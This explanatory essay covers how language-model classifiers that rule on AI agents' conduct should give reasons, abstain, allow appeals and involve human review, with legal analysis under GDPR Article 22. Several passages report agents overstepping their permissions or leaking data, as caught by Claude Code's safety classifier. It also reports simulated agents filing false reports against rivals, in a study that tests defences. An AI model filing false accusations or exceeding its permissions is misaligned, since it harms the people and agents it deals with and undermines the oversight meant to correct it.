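# Appeals, reasons and human review when an AI model rules on conduct

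## What a model's ruling on conduct is and whom it affects

A model classifier is a language model that labels conduct as permitted or forbidden under stated rules. Each label it gives a piece of conduct is a ruling. Much of this conduct now comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as buying or messaging, on behalf of a person or company, called the principal. A ruling has effects because other parties act on it. Software may block the action, a platform may shut the agent out, or the agent's counterparties (the people and other agents it deals with) may stop dealing with it.

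Some of these rulings will be wrong. Courts and licensing boards also make mistakes, so they turn away cases they cannot decide, give reasons, hear appeals and correct errors. How many of these procedures a model classifier needs depends on the effects of its rulings and whom a wrong one harms.

### Rule-maker, classifier, enforcer

A model classifier applies a rule to a case, but people write the rule and act on the result. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two freely downloadable models that work this way. A developer gives the model a written policy at the time of use, and the model reasons about whether a given message or chat breaks it. The same model may label a message as forbidden under one policy and permitted under another.

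Classifiers also rule on what an agent is about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. In auto mode a classifier checks each action instead, and this mode is now the default on four subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data or bypassing review, and users can add their own rules and exceptions, according to the website gu-log (2026). The software around the agent enforces the rules.

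Keeping the jobs separate matters when someone objects. A person who thinks a rule is unfair disagrees with whoever wrote it. A person who accepts the rule but says it does not fit the facts is challenging the ruling. A person who accepts both but thinks exclusion from a market is too heavy a response to a small breach has a complaint for the enforcers.

### Why independent parties would follow a label

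In Claude Code, one product both labels conduct and blocks it. The problem is harder when the label goes to many independent parties, each free to ignore it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, asked how law can work in such a setting without a police force, as it did among medieval merchants and in gold-rush California. In their account, a classification institution, which is an identifiable person or organisation, labels conduct as, for example, lawful or unlawful. (They borrowed the term from computer science, and their example of a classifier is a spam filter.) The institution need not punish anybody, because ordinary members of the community can use its labels to decide whom to punish, for instance by refusing to trade with them.

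Their model has two buyers and one seller who meet repeatedly. In each period the seller may get the chance to do something that benefits the seller and harms a buyer. Each buyer has a view of what counts as breach of contract, which neither the other buyer nor the seller can observe. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to contract in the next period, and a one-period boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join it. The buyers cannot communicate, so each needs another way to know when the other will boycott. A public institution that labels the seller's conduct provides one.

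Coordination alone is not enough to make the buyers boycott, because a buyer who boycotts also loses something. A buyer will join a boycott over a wrong done to someone else only if the institution's labels match that buyer's own view of what counts as a breach often enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. Since the boycott fails unless both buyers take part, the labels have to serve both. Hadfield and Weingast call this universality, and they acknowledge that it protects only the people whose participation is needed for enforcement.

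The other attributes on their list come from asking what a buyer has to be able to predict:

- **Publicity.** Everyone can consult the labels and the materials behind them.
- **Clarity and uniqueness.** Each case has one answer, which in practice requires a recognised authority to settle doubtful ones. Medieval Iceland had an official called the Law Speaker.
- **Stability.** A buyer pays for a boycott today in the hope of deterrence later, so the rules have to last.
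- **Generality, prospectivity and congruence.** A buyer can reason from the published materials to a case nobody foresaw, and later rulings do follow from those materials.
- **Impersonal, neutral reasoning.** The same facts give the same label whoever applies the rule, and the authority has no stake in the result.
- **Public reasoning and open process.** A buyer with a truly novel case can present evidence that only the buyer holds, and can argue for a label.

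This scheme leaves little room for vagueness, because each party has to predict the label and trust that everyone else will predict the same one. Suppose every buyer has a 90% chance of reading a vague rule correctly, independently of the others. Two buyers will both read it correctly 81% of the time, but ten buyers will all do so only 35% of the time. Hadfield argues in *Alignment is social* that an institution's authority comes from this kind of mutual expectation, in which everyone knows that everyone else will look to the institution before deciding whom to punish. Hadfield adds that a written constitution makes little sense without bodies to settle what its general phrases mean. The same is true of a written policy that a developer gives to a model.

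Some evidence suggests that people consider procedure when they decide whether to help enforce a ruling. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview, Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders resolve disputes. The researchers asked respondents whether they would help enforce a ruling by the elders, such as one fining a goat thief three goats. Respondents felt less obliged to help if the elders had skipped the required step of announcing the meeting in all the villages. The team was still analysing its data and the interview gives no figures, so this evidence is suggestive at most. But it fits the theory's prediction, which is not obvious, since the verdict was the same either way.

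Without explicit labels, AI agents are currently bad at learning rules from who gets shunned. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer agent joined a group that was discussing hard exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "because" with a made-up word, and it gave no help with the answers to a newcomer that broke the rule. Across 48 such rules, newcomers that had only a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed to follow them, even when they ran on a frontier model. Components designed to infer norms helped, though unevenly. Agents with these components also copied the group's meaningless habits, and kept doing so when copying carried a penalty. The rules were deliberately silly, so agents may do better with familiar ones such as a ban on bribery. Still, an agent that is shunned without explanation may learn the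 wrong lesson or none, whereas an explicit ruling can identify the rule at issue for both the agent and its principal.

### A proposed institution for AI agents

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes classification institutions for AI agents, called Model Specification Institutions. Each would bring stakeholders together under set selection rules, in a body such as a citizens' assembly or an expert panel, to write and maintain a document stating what agents may and may not do. AI developers would not choose the members. The institution would use the document to produce sets of worked examples and reward models (programs that score an agent's behaviour during training), so that developers could train agents to comply.

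It would also provide or support an interface that agents query while they work. An agent unsure about a planned action would send a description of it and receive a ruling. In a doubtful case, the interface could immediately put the question to a jury of people or return a model's prediction of what such a jury would decide. Juries would regularly hear actual cases to check the predictions. This is a proposal within a research agenda, and there is no record of how well such a body would rule.

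In one of their examples, a retailers' trade association could set up such an institution and commit its members to keeping political pressure out of their agents' choice of suppliers. Retailers would be free to stay out. An agent might be able to work out from a general statement of the norm that it may not drop a supplier for opposing an official's re-election. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the right choice would be less clear, and a jury might have to decide.

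### The shop owner's purchasing agent

Suppose a sole trader with one shop belongs to such an association and leaves purchasing to an AI agent. A local official messages the agent, urging it to stop buying from a certain supplier, and shortly afterwards the agent drops that supplier. The association forbids agents to yield to political pressure, and its model classifier rules that this agent did. Other businesses' agents look up the ruling and stop trading with the shop's agent. The trader says the agent dropped the supplier because it kept delivering late, not because of the official's message.

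The dispute is about why the agent acted, since nobody contests the rule, the message or the timing. The evidence that could settle it (order dates, delivery dates, earlier complaints to the supplier) is in the trader's records. Hadfield and Weingast's model doesn't face this difficulty, because its buyers observe everything the seller does and need help only with classifying it. The ruling in the shop owner's case also includes a finding of fact, which a classifier can get wrong even if it applies the rule correctly.

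The trader, as principal, stands to lose most. A sole trader has no separate company to absorb the damage, and a shop that cannot buy stock soon has nothing to sell. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that users should ordinarily be entitled to reach services through agents they have authorised, and that platforms should justify any restriction by citing concrete or reasonably expected harms. If separate trading partners all refuse to deal with a shop at once, they shut it out as thoroughly as a platform could. The trader also cannot count on the other members' self-interest for protection, because the boycott works without one small shop. Universality, as the theory defines it, therefore does not extend to the shop's owner.

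The agent loses trading partners and gets a bad record because of the ruling. Its logs are evidence whether or not it should also be able to speak for itself.

The supplier's position is more awkward than it looks. If the ruling is right, the supplier lost a customer over politics and the ruling is a vindication. If it is wrong, the supplier has a vindication it did not earn, and any appeal will turn on whether its deliveries were late, so its own reputation is at stake in a dispute between other people. (The official, too, stands accused by implication.)

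The label also affects the counterparties, who each gave up a customer because of it. They may have felt obliged to. Hadfield and colleagues want AI agents to help enforce the law in this way, by refusing business with those who flout it, since incentives to comply would otherwise weaken as agents replace people in ordinary trade. Counterparties who boycott a trader by mistake lose business for no benefit, so they have their own reason to want to hear of a reversal. If each had judged the affair separately, some would probably have believed the trader and kept selling. A shared label removes those differences in judgment, which makes the boycott effective but also means that one mistake can cut the trader off from every counterparty at once.

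### Two kinds of error

A wrongful ruling (a false positive) labels permitted conduct as forbidden, and a missed violation (a false negative) does the reverse. If the trader is telling the truth, the ruling against the shop's agent is wrongful. If the agent had really given in to the official and the classifier had labeled its conduct as permitted, that would have been a missed violation, and it would have harmed the supplier.

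Reducing one kind of error, false positives or misses, tends to increase the other. The Claude Code classifier has two stages, and gu-log gives Anthropic's figures for the first stage alone and for the full system. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage had a false positive rate of 8.5%, which the full system cut to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Misses also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

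Low error rates alone don't show how far to trust an adverse ruling, because that also depends on how common violations are. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 actions, or 10,000, are forbidden, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 9,500 forbidden actions, misses 500, and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 permitted ones. Of its 19,400 adverse rulings, 51% are wrong.

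In general, if a share *p* of actions is forbidden, the classifier catches a share *t* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the wrongful share of adverse rulings is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]. The result swings widely with *p*:

| Share of actions forbidden | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrongful share of adverse rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
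| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

So the better behaved a population of agents is, the less an adverse ruling proves about any one of them. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. In the 1% case, the classifier judges 98.96% of actions correctly, while a program that labelled everything as permitted would get 99% right. A better classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the 0.4% and 17% error rates reported for Claude Code, and violations still at 1%, about a third of adverse rulings would be wrongful. Those rates come from programming commands, and an agent's reason for dropping a supplier is surely harder to judge than whether a command deletes files.

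The measured rates also depend on who decided the right answers, and how. In the AI2050 interview, Hadfield reports an experiment in which one group of people was asked whether the clothes in a picture had short sleeves, and another was asked whether the same clothes broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group said yes less often. So a developer who tests a classifier against answers to the factual question would be using a harsher standard than people apply when they know they are judging someone.

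The arithmetic also holds only if nobody steers cases towards the classifier, and competitors have an incentive to do so. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings in which agents competed for rewards and could report one another for breaking rules. Half of the agents were bad actors, either explicitly instructed to win at all costs or given extra training on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code. When any report led to removal, the agents with the extra training filed false reports against rivals in two of the settings, and well-behaved agents there were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Having a small language model check each report first gave a better balance of right and wrong removals in at least eleven of twelve test conditions.

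That is good evidence for checking accusations before acting on them. It is weaker evidence about how reliable the checkers are, because the researchers used another language model to decide who had really broken a rule, and that model agreed with a more expensive one on only 81–89% of agents. These were also simulations in which no agent tried to fool the checker itself, whereas a rival shop that wanted the trader gone might.

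### The order of the procedure

The trader and the reviewer of the trader's complaint cannot tell from an error rate whether this particular ruling is wrong. They can tell only from the facts of the case, so they need a procedure for introducing those facts.

The classifier first decides whether to rule or abstain. If it abstains, it issues no ruling and the case usually passes to a person. Abstaining might have been right here, because the classifier had a message and a dropped supplier but no evidence about motive. If it does rule, the next step is to give the trader reasons, because a trader who does not know that the ruling rested on timing will not think to send in the delivery records. The trader can then appeal, which means formally requesting a new decision on the ruling. The appeal leads to human review, in which a person who has the evidence and the authority to change the result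 decides the case afresh. If the reviewer finds for the trader, the correction has to reach the agents that stopped trading as well as the association's own files.

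## What the law already requires of automated decisions

In the European Union, a model classifier that rules on people's conduct may already come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that machines take about people without human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone, and to an EU directive of 1995. Article 22 is not specific to any technology, so it applies to a language model as well as to a simple credit-scoring formula.

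Two of the GDPR's terms matter here. A data subject is the living person whom the data concern, and a controller is whoever decides why and how to process those data. In the shop owner's case the data subject would be the trader, and the controller would be the retailers' association, which runs the classifier. (The trading partners who look up the ruling and act on it may be controllers as well.)

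### The three conditions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects that person in a similarly significant way.

A decision is an outcome for a particular person. Typically, a company collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome such as a refused loan. For years it was unclear whether a company that only produced the score had made a decision. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 largely settled that question.

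Most arguments are about the word "solely". In guidelines adopted in 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national privacy regulators, said that human involvement has to be meaningful and that a decision given only a token review is still automated. Otherwise, a company could avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve" on every output. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found that the staff's part was little more than a symbolic act.

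A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when a company cancels a contract or an office refuses a social benefit. A similarly significant effect is harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The Working Party also looked at how long an effect lasts, how far it changes a person's circumstances or choices, and whether it shuts the person out of something. By those tests, Claude Code's classifier falls well outside Article 22 when it blocks a single command, because the programmer can run the command by hand. A ruling that makes someone lose their suppliers could fall within it.

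### Exceptions, safeguards and the force of the rule

A controller may take a fully automated decision with significant effects in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The data subject has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the data subject obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a law, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards. Under Article 22(4), a fully automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or political opinions, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Other articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In case C-203/22,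 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about what kind of right this is. Some saw it as similar to a right to object, which would let a company automate its decisions until an affected person complains. The Working Party read it as a prohibition, which means that a company needs one of the three exceptions before it starts. The Court of Justice settled the dispute under the current text in the SCHUFA judgment, holding that the paragraph lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it.

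The role of an appeal depends on whether the law gives people a right to object to automated decisions or prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. Under a right to object, a good appeal procedure would be enough. The classifier could rule on everything, and a person could review the cases in which someone complained. Under a prohibition, if no exception applied, a person should have been involved before the ruling took effect, and a later appeal cannot make that ruling lawful. The GDPR does require something like an appeal, but as a condition of using an exception.

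### A score can be the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies these scores to banks. In case C-634/21, a lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information about them from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

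The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

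The same reasoning fits the classification institutions that Hadfield and Weingast describe. Such an institution could argue, as SCHUFA did, that it merely informs people who then make up their own minds. But the institution is useless unless people follow its labels. The better it coordinates them, the more strongly they draw on its rulings, and the harder it becomes to deny that the rulings are decisions. (An institution that everyone ignored would have no trouble with Article 22.)

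It is unclear how strong the reliance has to be. A bank that nearly always follows the score clearly relies on it strongly enough, but a trading partner who weighs an adverse ruling against ten years of good dealings with the shop may not be relying on the ruling strongly enough. The SCHUFA score was also a forecast of someone's future conduct, whereas a ruling is a finding about something an agent has already done. This difference probably doesn't matter, because Article 22 covers automated processing in general and not just forecasts, but the Court did not have to consider it.

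The score counts as an automated decision even if a clerk at the bank signed the refusal, provided the clerk relied on the score heavily enough. So the retailers' association can't depend on the involvement of its trading partners' staff. If no person took part in the ruling and those staff simply act on it, the ruling can still be fully automated.

### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after one against Meta for transferring data to the United States. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts without any human decision. It did so temporarily when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. Deactivated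 drivers earned nothing through Uber. The suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips they did not intend to complete, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The investigation began after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French privacy regulator. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that, in incidents between 2018 and 2022, Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the breach of the prohibition rested on a "complete absence of human intervention", and the decisions significantly affected drivers because a driver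 with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money.

Uber has appealed, disputing the size of the fine and some of the facts, and no court has given a final judgment. Sterling reports Uber as saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which sounds more like an admission that it once did. Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, since only 126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground, and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates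 that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

If the decision against Uber survives the appeal, it will weaken the argument that quick correction makes a classifier lawful. The authority counted temporary deactivations as significant, even though Uber calls them brief. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". This follows the prohibition reading, under which a person must review a decision before it takes effect, and a chance to complain afterwards is not a substitute. The authority's decision, which Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, describes the breach as a violation of drivers' rights. This fits the prohibition reading, because the right is violated as soon as the software acts alone.

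The case is less useful on token review, because the authority found no human involvement at all and so did not have to decide how much would have been enough. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, and the violations have stopped, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary. That suggests the new arrangement satisfies the authority, but the summary does not describe what the reviewers do.

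### The shop owner's case in three versions

Whether Article 22 helps in the shop owner's case depends first on who is complaining. The table shows which answers are settled law and which are inferences from SCHUFA and the Uber decision.

| | Sole trader | Company | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR protect the complainant? | Yes (settled) | No, with narrow exceptions (settled) | No (settled) |
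| Is the ruling a decision? | Probably, if trading partners rely on it heavily (inference) | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes, unless a person with real power over the result took part (settled) | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Is the effect significant? | Very probably (inference) | Does not arise | Does not arise |

The GDPR protects living people, including sole traders. Many of Uber's drivers were also self-employed. The trader's partners have agents that look up the ruling and then refuse to deal, so the partners rely on it very heavily. If those agents refuse automatically, the refusals may themselves be automated decisions, and the trader could complain to the partners as well as to the association.

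Any one refusal may have little effect, since a shop can usually replace one supplier. The trader's best argument is that the ruling itself is the decision, so its effect is the loss of all the suppliers at once. This argument follows naturally from SCHUFA, but it extends the judgment, which concerned one lender and one loan.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest a jury of people for doubtful cases. If the jury really considered the trader's case, its ruling would fall outside Article 22. A ruling based on a model's prediction of the jury's verdict would still fall under Article 22, however accurate the prediction, because no person would have considered the case.

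If all three conditions hold, the association needs an exception. In the example, no law authorises its rulings. It might rely on the trader's membership contract, but it would have to show that automating the ruling is necessary for that contract, and under the Working Party's guidelines automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work. One person could read one message and a few delivery records in an afternoon, though an association with thousands of disputes a day would have a better argument. Consent is no easier to rely on, because it has to be freely given, and a trader who can join only by agreeing to automated rulings has little choice.

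If the supplier is an individual and the official's message mentions the supplier's politics, the classifier would arguably be using data about political opinions. Under Article 22(4), the membership contract would then no longer be enough to permit the automated decision. This inference is more speculative than the others, because the data would concern the supplier's opinions and not the trader's.

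So the association should probably have a person decide before it publishes an adverse ruling against a sole trader. If a valid exception based on the contract or consent applies, it may let the classifier rule first, but must then offer the trader human intervention and a way to contest the result.

If the trader had incorporated the shop, the ruling, the boycott and the empty shelves would be the same, but Article 22 would not apply, because the GDPR does not protect companies as such. The Court of Justice held in *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010) that a legal person may claim the EU's fundamental right to protection of personal data where its official name identifies a real person. The owner of a one-person company in their own name might try to build on that. An employee whom the ruling blamed by name would also have rights, but these would belong to the employee.

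A company has some protection under other laws. The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 governs how online marketplaces may restrict or suspend the businesses that sell through them, and requires marketplaces to handle complaints internally. The EU's Digital Services Act also has complaint rules for online platforms. But the 2019 regulation protects businesses as sellers to consumers, and the shop's agent was buying. Its rules on suspensions and complaints would also lapse at the end of 2032 under the compromise text explained in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Otherwise, an incorporated shop has whatever appeal the association's own rules allow. A law about personal data was bound to cover only people, but that limit is odd for rulings on the conduct of agents, since a small company can be as helpless against a boycott as a sole trader.

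An AI agent is not a living person, so it has no rights under the GDPR. Courts have also been unwilling to let businesses treat their software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which mentions the case, calls for a new legal framework for agents, but it would still register an agent as a legal object tied to an identified legal person. Nothing obvious in Article 22 stops a trader from having an agent draft and send a complaint, though the right to complain would still be the trader's.

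### Counterparts outside the GDPR

British law has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so the British rule on token review resembles the EU one. But a controller now needs an exception only for decisions that use sensitive data. It may automate other significant decisions if it tells the person affected about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British retailers' association could therefore let its classifier rule alone on most matters and have a person review the decision when a sole trader objected. In the EU, the same procedure would probably be unlawful without an exception.

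Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to an explanation of a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects which they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so a person can use Article 86 even when a human reviewer's involvement has taken the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 does not entitle anyone to a new decision, and it covers only systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Policing shopkeepers' agents is not on that list, so Article 86 would probably not help the trader.

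It is uncertain when people can start relying on Article 86. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Digital Watch reported in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* that a compromise version would postpone certain obligations for systems on the list to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main obligations on high-risk systems, so the delay may not cover it.

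California's rules on automated decision-making technology start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions in listed fields, including lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is the Working Party's idea of meaningful review, but as a binding definition. People can normally opt out of automated decisions, but for many decisions a business may withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Losing wholesale suppliers is not obviously in any of the listed fields, so the trader might well fall outside these rules too.

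American courts have also begun to consider the role of the company whose software shaped a decision, as well as the company that announced it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues also mention, a federal court let a claim proceed on the theory that a vendor of AI screening had acted as the employer's agent. The legal basis is quite different from that in SCHUFA, but in both cases the maker of the assessment had to answer for its part in how someone else used it.

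Colorado is still writing the rules for its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, commented on the interim draft of 6 October 2026 and summarised the comment in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill asks for reviewers with the authority to change a decision, records of what they actually considered, and protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. That last request would matter most to the shop owner, who could run out of stock before a reviewer opened the file. Thornhill proposed these measures to the state's Department of Law and does not suggest that Colorado already requires all of them.

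Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal government departments, not private businesses, but its method is worth copying. A department first rates a system's likely impact on a four-level scale, based on how serious and reversible the effects are, and higher levels bring more duties. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Article 22, by contrast, applies its full prohibition to decisions above a single threshold and nothing to those below it. A graded rule suits classifiers better because the same model might block a harmless command in one case and shut a shop out of its market in another.

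### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data and privacy laws that is separate from the AI Act amendments. The Commission's version would have kept the exceptions but rewritten the article as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this made it easier to automate decisions that are now under a general ban. Governments in the Council also had reservations, and their first compromise draft seems to have dropped the restructuring. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed that change in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

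The amendment came back in April 2026 in a weaker form. According to the Council's explanatory note of 17 April, the new text keeps a prohibition with limited exceptions and the right not to be subject to automated decisions. All three exceptions stay as they are. The only real change is to the meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception, and it appears in recital 38, part of the law's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create rules of their own.

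Under the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a controller may rely on the contract exception even if a human could also have taken the decision. Where several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive one. This test compares automated methods only with each other, not with a decision made by a person.

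This would spare the retailers' association the objection that someone could have read the delivery records in an afternoon. The association would still have to show that the ruling itself was necessary for the membership contract, which is far from obvious when the purpose is to warn third parties. If it succeeded, the classifier could rule first, and the trader would depend on the safeguards in Article 22(3), which recital 38 does not change. A person would become involved only after the boycott had begun, so the speed and quality of the appeal would matter more than under the present law.

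The Council of the European Union announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The recital's wording may have changed between June and October, and may change again. The Council can start negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission only once the Parliament has settled its own position, which it had not done when White wrote *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October. National leaders had asked in March for a deal by the end of the year. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new text, the current Article 22 applies in full.

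## Deciding which cases the model should not decide

Where the law requires a person to decide, that requirement holds however accurate the classifier is. Elsewhere, whoever runs the classifier has to choose which cases to defer, meaning pass to another decision-maker, usually a person. A retailers' association that deferred every dispute would give its reviewers more cases than they could handle, but if it deferred none, its classifier would have to guess why the shop's agent dropped a supplier.

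### The cost rule

In engineering, a reject option lets a system decline to answer. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. A machine can leave a character it can't identify to a clerk, which is worthwhile if the clerk costs less than the machine's mistakes would.

The same reasoning applies to rulings. Let *c* be the harm from a wrong ruling, *r* the burden of a review, *h* the chance that the human reviewer gets the case wrong, and *q* the chance that the classifier does.

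- If the classifier rules, the expected cost is *qc*.
- If it defers, the expected cost is *r* + *hc*, because someone has to pay for the review and the reviewer may also err.

Deferral is cheaper when *qc* > *r* + *hc*. Dividing by *c* gives the rule: defer when *q* > *r*/*c* + *h*.

Suppose a wrong ruling costs 100, a review costs 4 and the reviewer errs in 6% of cases. Deferring then costs 10 on average, 4 for the review and 6 for the reviewer's errors, so the classifier should defer whenever its own chance of error is above 10%. If that chance is 25%, ruling costs 25 on average and the classifier should defer. If it is 3%, ruling costs only 3 and the classifier should rule. With a reviewer who never erred, the threshold would drop to 4%, so in this example the reviewer's errors raise the threshold more than the cost of the review does.

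The threshold depends on whose losses *c* includes. If the association counted only its own, such as the trouble of handling a complaint, *c* might be 10 instead of 100. The threshold would then be 46%, and the association would publish rulings that were almost as likely to be wrong as right, leaving the trader to bear the losses it hadn't counted.

The rule also treats both kinds of error alike, which is rarely right. Suppose a wrongful ruling costs 100 but a missed violation only 25, and the reviewer errs in 6% of cases either way. The classifier should then label conduct as forbidden only if the chance that it was forbidden is above about 94%. It should label conduct as permitted if that chance is below about 34%, and defer everything in between. (With equal costs of 100, the two limits would be 90% and 10%.)

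### Calibration

Nobody observes *q* directly, so in practice the classifier's own confidence has to serve as an estimate of it. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%.

Suppose a classifier reports a 5% chance of error on a group of cases but is wrong on 20% of them. Under the cost rule, it decides those cases itself at an average cost of 20 each, when deferring them would have cost 10. If it instead reports a 15% chance of error when the true rate is 3%, it defers the cases to people at a cost of 10 each, when deciding them itself would have cost an average of 3.

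Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier's confidence useful for choosing which cases to defer. The classifier also has to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong than in those it gets right. One that is right in 85% of cases and reports 85% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases it is more likely to get wrong.

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work reporting that confidence stated in words is poorly calibrated and changes with the prompt and the model. The alternative is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, if the developer makes them available.

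### The share decided and the error rate

Selective classification is the general name for letting a classifier decide some cases and abstain on the rest. Suppose 1,000 disputes fall into four groups. The classifier would be wrong on 2% of the first 600, 8% of the next 200, 20% of the next 100 and 40% of the last 100. As above, each deferred case costs 10 and each wrong ruling costs 100.

| Cases the classifier decides | Wrong rulings | Error rate among decided cases | Total cost |
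|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 88 | 8.8% | 8,800 |
| The safest 900 | 48 | 5.3% | 5,800 |
| The safest 800 | 28 | 3.5% | 4,800 |
| The safest 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 5,200 |
| None | 0 | – | 10,000 |

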